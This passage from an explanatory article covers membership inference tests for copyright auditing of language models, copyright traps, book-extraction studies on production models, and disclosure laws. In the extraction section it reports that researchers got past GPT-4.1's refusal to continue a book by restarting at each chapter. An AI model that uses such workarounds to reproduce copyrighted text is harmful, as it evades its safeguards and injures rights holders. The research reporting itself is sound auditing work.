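4. Use a statistical test to check whether the published work scores more like training data than the drafts do.

On Pythia, this gave p-values below 0.1 for every part of the Pile tested, using about 1,000 passages each. Comparing two sets of held-out text gave p-values above 0.5, so there were no false alarms. However, a threshold of 0.1 is lenient because it allows a false alarm for up to one in ten collections that the model never trained on.

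The method also requires that the two sets differ only in whether the model trained on them. Drafts that differ from the edited, published text could bring back the problem that undermined the book test, and a larger collection would not help, because a systematic difference doesn't average out. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never trained on with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

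## What the test can add to training-data transparency

Meeus and colleagues proposed their test as developers were becoming more secretive about training data. Meta, for example, had described the sources behind the first LLaMA but declined to do so for LLaMA 2. Some authors were suing over Books3, and more than 15,000 signed an open letter from the Authors Guild asking AI companies to protect their work. Meeus and colleagues argued that regulators, authors and users could use the test to check for themselves whether a model had been trained on a particular document.

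Meeus and colleagues were more cautious by August 2024, when they presented the paper at USENIX Security. Their slides still put two claims next to the score of 0.86 for books. The first is that fairness researchers or content creators can audit a model to see if it trained on a specific piece of content. The second is that detecting one item among billions "might have IP implications", for example for fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. But the last slide adds a caveat that the proceedings paper lacks, leaving open whether the test works on a clean comparison and whether such a comparison is even possible for a real-world model.

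Auditors could not use even a working test on every developer's models. A company can withhold the token probabilities that the test needs, and if it also keeps its sources and training cut-off date secret, an auditor has to guess which documents are members. OpenLLaMA posed neither problem, but its training data was already public. The test would be most useful for models like LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, whose developers released the models but not the training data.

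### Why a high score is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that membership inference cannot prove that a production model trained on a particular work. Their objection concerns the false positive rate. Anyone who accuses a developer has to show that the test would rarely flag the work if the model had not trained on it:

FPR = Pr(test flags book x | model trained without x)

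The book stays fixed here, and the probability is over training runs. Measuring that probability would require retraining the model without the book, probably many times, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do that.

Researchers usually estimate the test's false positive rate from how often it flags other books that the model never saw, but the rate for the book in question can be very different. Zhang and colleagues imagine a work that would be easy to predict after half of all training runs, even if none of them included it, while every other unseen work would stay hard to predict. A test that flags easy works would have a false positive rate of 50% for this work, but the measured rate would be zero because the test would never flag the others.

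Meeus and colleagues compared papers from February and March 2023, just before and just after the cut-off. Comparing texts so close in date removes much of the difference in wording, but it provides little evidence about older works. The stated cut-off may also be wrong, or developers may have collected some sources much earlier. If a developer last downloaded arXiv in 2022, papers from just before a 2023 cut-off would not be in the data. The test would then find nothing, even if the model had trained on every older paper.

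Unpublished drafts, which Maini and colleagues suggested as comparison texts, can also mislead because publication spreads a book's details across the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". Even then, a model trained only on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages would find the published book easier to predict than a copy with the other name, because those pages use "Harry Potter".

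This is a strong argument against an outsider's test of a closed model. A developer could answer it by training a comparison model, as Banaei and colleagues did for OLMo 2, but a developer willing to do that could look the book up in its training data instead. The argument matters less if an author only wants to know whether a book is worth investigating, since a false alarm then does less harm. But the test's near-chance scores on clean comparisons make it a poor guide for that too. Developers could also weaken the evidence by rewording training text, which Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found makes membership tests less effective in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*.

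### Planting text before publication

The false positive rate is much easier to bound if part of a text is chosen at random before publication. A news publisher could generate 1,000 random strings, hide one in an article and keep the other 999 private. Later, the publisher ranks all 1,000 by how predictable the model finds them. If the model never trained on the article, the published string has no reason to rank above the others. With N strings in total, its chance of landing in the top k is limited:

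FPR ≤ k / N

If the string ranks in the top ten of 1,000, the risk of a false accusation is therefore at most 1%, and the test requires no retraining. The string must be meaningless so that no one quotes or discusses it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which work similarly but use a secret key to influence word choice throughout the text.

Some of the researchers behind the book test had already tried planting text. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) takes its name from the fictitious streets that mapmakers add to catch copyists. The researchers worked with the team training CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code. They put a different trap into each of 7,500 Project Gutenberg books. Most traps were passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens generated with LLaMA 2, and each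 was inserted 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times at random places in its book. For non-members, they generated more passages in the same way and left them out of the training data.

They also ran the original book test on 1,000 books without traps, half in the training data and half held out at random. In this clean test on books, the method scored 0.513, barely better than guessing. The researchers concluded that this small model memorised less than OpenLLaMA. Their text-only control, published four months later, suggests instead that the score was low because random selection had removed the differences in wording between the two groups. Both the model and the way of choosing books had changed, so the result can't show which explanation is right.

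The traps did better, but only when they were long and repeated many times. The best method in the original paper was Ratio, with LLaMA 2 as the reference model. The *SoK* follow-up later tested the same traps again. These are the Ratio AUCs for 100-token traps:

| Copies of the trap in the book | *Copyright Traps* | *SoK* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| 100 | 0.639 | 0.617 |
| 1,000 | 0.748 | 0.704 |

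CroissantLLM was trained on each book twice, so traps with 1,000 copies appeared about 2,000 times in training. For these traps, the original paper reported a Ratio AUC of 0.627 at 50 tokens and 0.557 at 25 tokens. Less predictable traps were easier to detect. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to 0.8 for the least predictable.

That is not practical for a novelist, because a 100-token trap repeated 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens, which would double the length of an average book in the experiment. Meeus and colleagues suggest that the method suits online publishers better, because they can spread a trap across many articles and hide it from readers in the page's code. The researchers confirmed that a web crawler picked up a hidden trap.

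The trap still has to survive until training, and developers often remove repeated text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examines inexact copies as a way around this, but includes the caveat that an informed developer could target the traps directly. A single trap is also weak evidence. At an AUC of 0.748, a planted trap ranks above about three-quarters of the unused ones on average, which is far from the top 1%. A publisher would probably have to combine results from many traps.

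Traps cannot help with books already in circulation. The copies in Books3 don't contain any, and a trap in a new edition could only show whether a model trained on that edition.

### Extracting the text of a book

If a model given the first sentence of a novel produces thousands of words of what follows, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues also accept this as sound evidence, provided the prompt is short and the output is long and hard to guess. This method needs no token probabilities, so it can work on commercial models that the book test can't be used on.

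Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried it on four such models in August and September 2025. They chose thirteen books, eleven of them still in US copyright, and gave each model only a short passage from the opening. They counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. These are the shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered in their best runs:

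| Model | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Even the 4.0% extracted from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cut-offs, and extracted nothing. The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them by how much they had memorised.

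These results show that the extracted passages were in the training data, but not where the developer got them or, for a partly extracted book, whether the developer had the rest.

A failed extraction shows much less. Most runs on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. The researchers got nothing from any of the models for the control novel or for *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance that is in Books3. The developers may not have used the romance, or the models may have trained on it without memorising it. Safeguards can also hide memorised text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but the researchers extracted more text by restarting at each chapter.

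The choice of books also made success more likely, because the researchers mostly picked books that an earlier study had found heavily memorised by another model, Llama 3.1 70B. The test is less likely to succeed on a little-known book. Membership inference was supposed to help in these cases, where a model has trained on a book but can't reproduce it.

Extraction can also matter in litigation because a German court found in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their results in January 2026.

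### What disclosure laws require

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, but it should be broad in coverage rather than technically detailed, for example by listing the main data collections. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the required information as a "common minimal baseline". Providers must give the types and overall size of the data, name large public datasets and list the web domains they scraped most heavily.

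Developers don't have to list individual works in their training-data summaries, so authors usually can't tell from a summary whether a model trained on their book. A summary could help if it named a dataset with known contents. An author who saw Books3 listed could search that dataset for their title, though the developer might have trained on only part of it.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, also requires developers to describe their datasets but not to name individual works, such as books. Developers must post a high-level summary that includes the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material.

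The TRAIN Act, a bill first introduced in the US Senate in 2024, would come closer to letting authors find out whether a developer used their books. It would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that the developer used their work. If the developer failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. That presumption could decide a lawsuit about a particular book, but the author still wouldn't know for certain whether the book was in the data.

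Developers oppose itemised lists for several reasons. Ertan and colleagues mention the protection of proprietary datasets, privacy law, contracts with data suppliers and the risk of being sued. A full list could also show competitors which sources a company considers worth using. Rights holders reply that they can't license their work, object to its use or sue over it if they don't know a developer has it. A summary by dataset leaves out this information, which is what they need most.

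### How the authors showed use in Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in August 2024. The evidence that it had used their books came from the company's own records and its answers in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) how Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and then at least seven million more books from two other pirate libraries. Most Books3 filenames included the book's title, and the other two libraries came with catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs. Anthropic later also bought and scanned print books, including all the works in the case. The court found that at least one work by each author had gone through every stage from the company's library to model training.

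Anthropic was less forthcoming about which copies it had used for which model. It said it couldn't count all the copies it had made for training, and it handed over a spreadsheet showing the make-up of its training data, then took it back. Because Anthropic was asking for a ruling before trial, the judge held the gaps in the record against it.

Ertan and colleagues point out that the court did not rely on any technical analysis of the model's behaviour. Discovery answered the question about named books, and the catalogues suggest that itemised disclosure would often be feasible, at least for books. But getting those answers took a lawsuit, and a reliable membership test could help other authors decide whether to bring one.

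A membership test would not have settled the main issue in this case, though. The judge ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. It had both pirated and purchased copies of some of the authors' books, and the test can't show which copy a model trained on if the text is the same.
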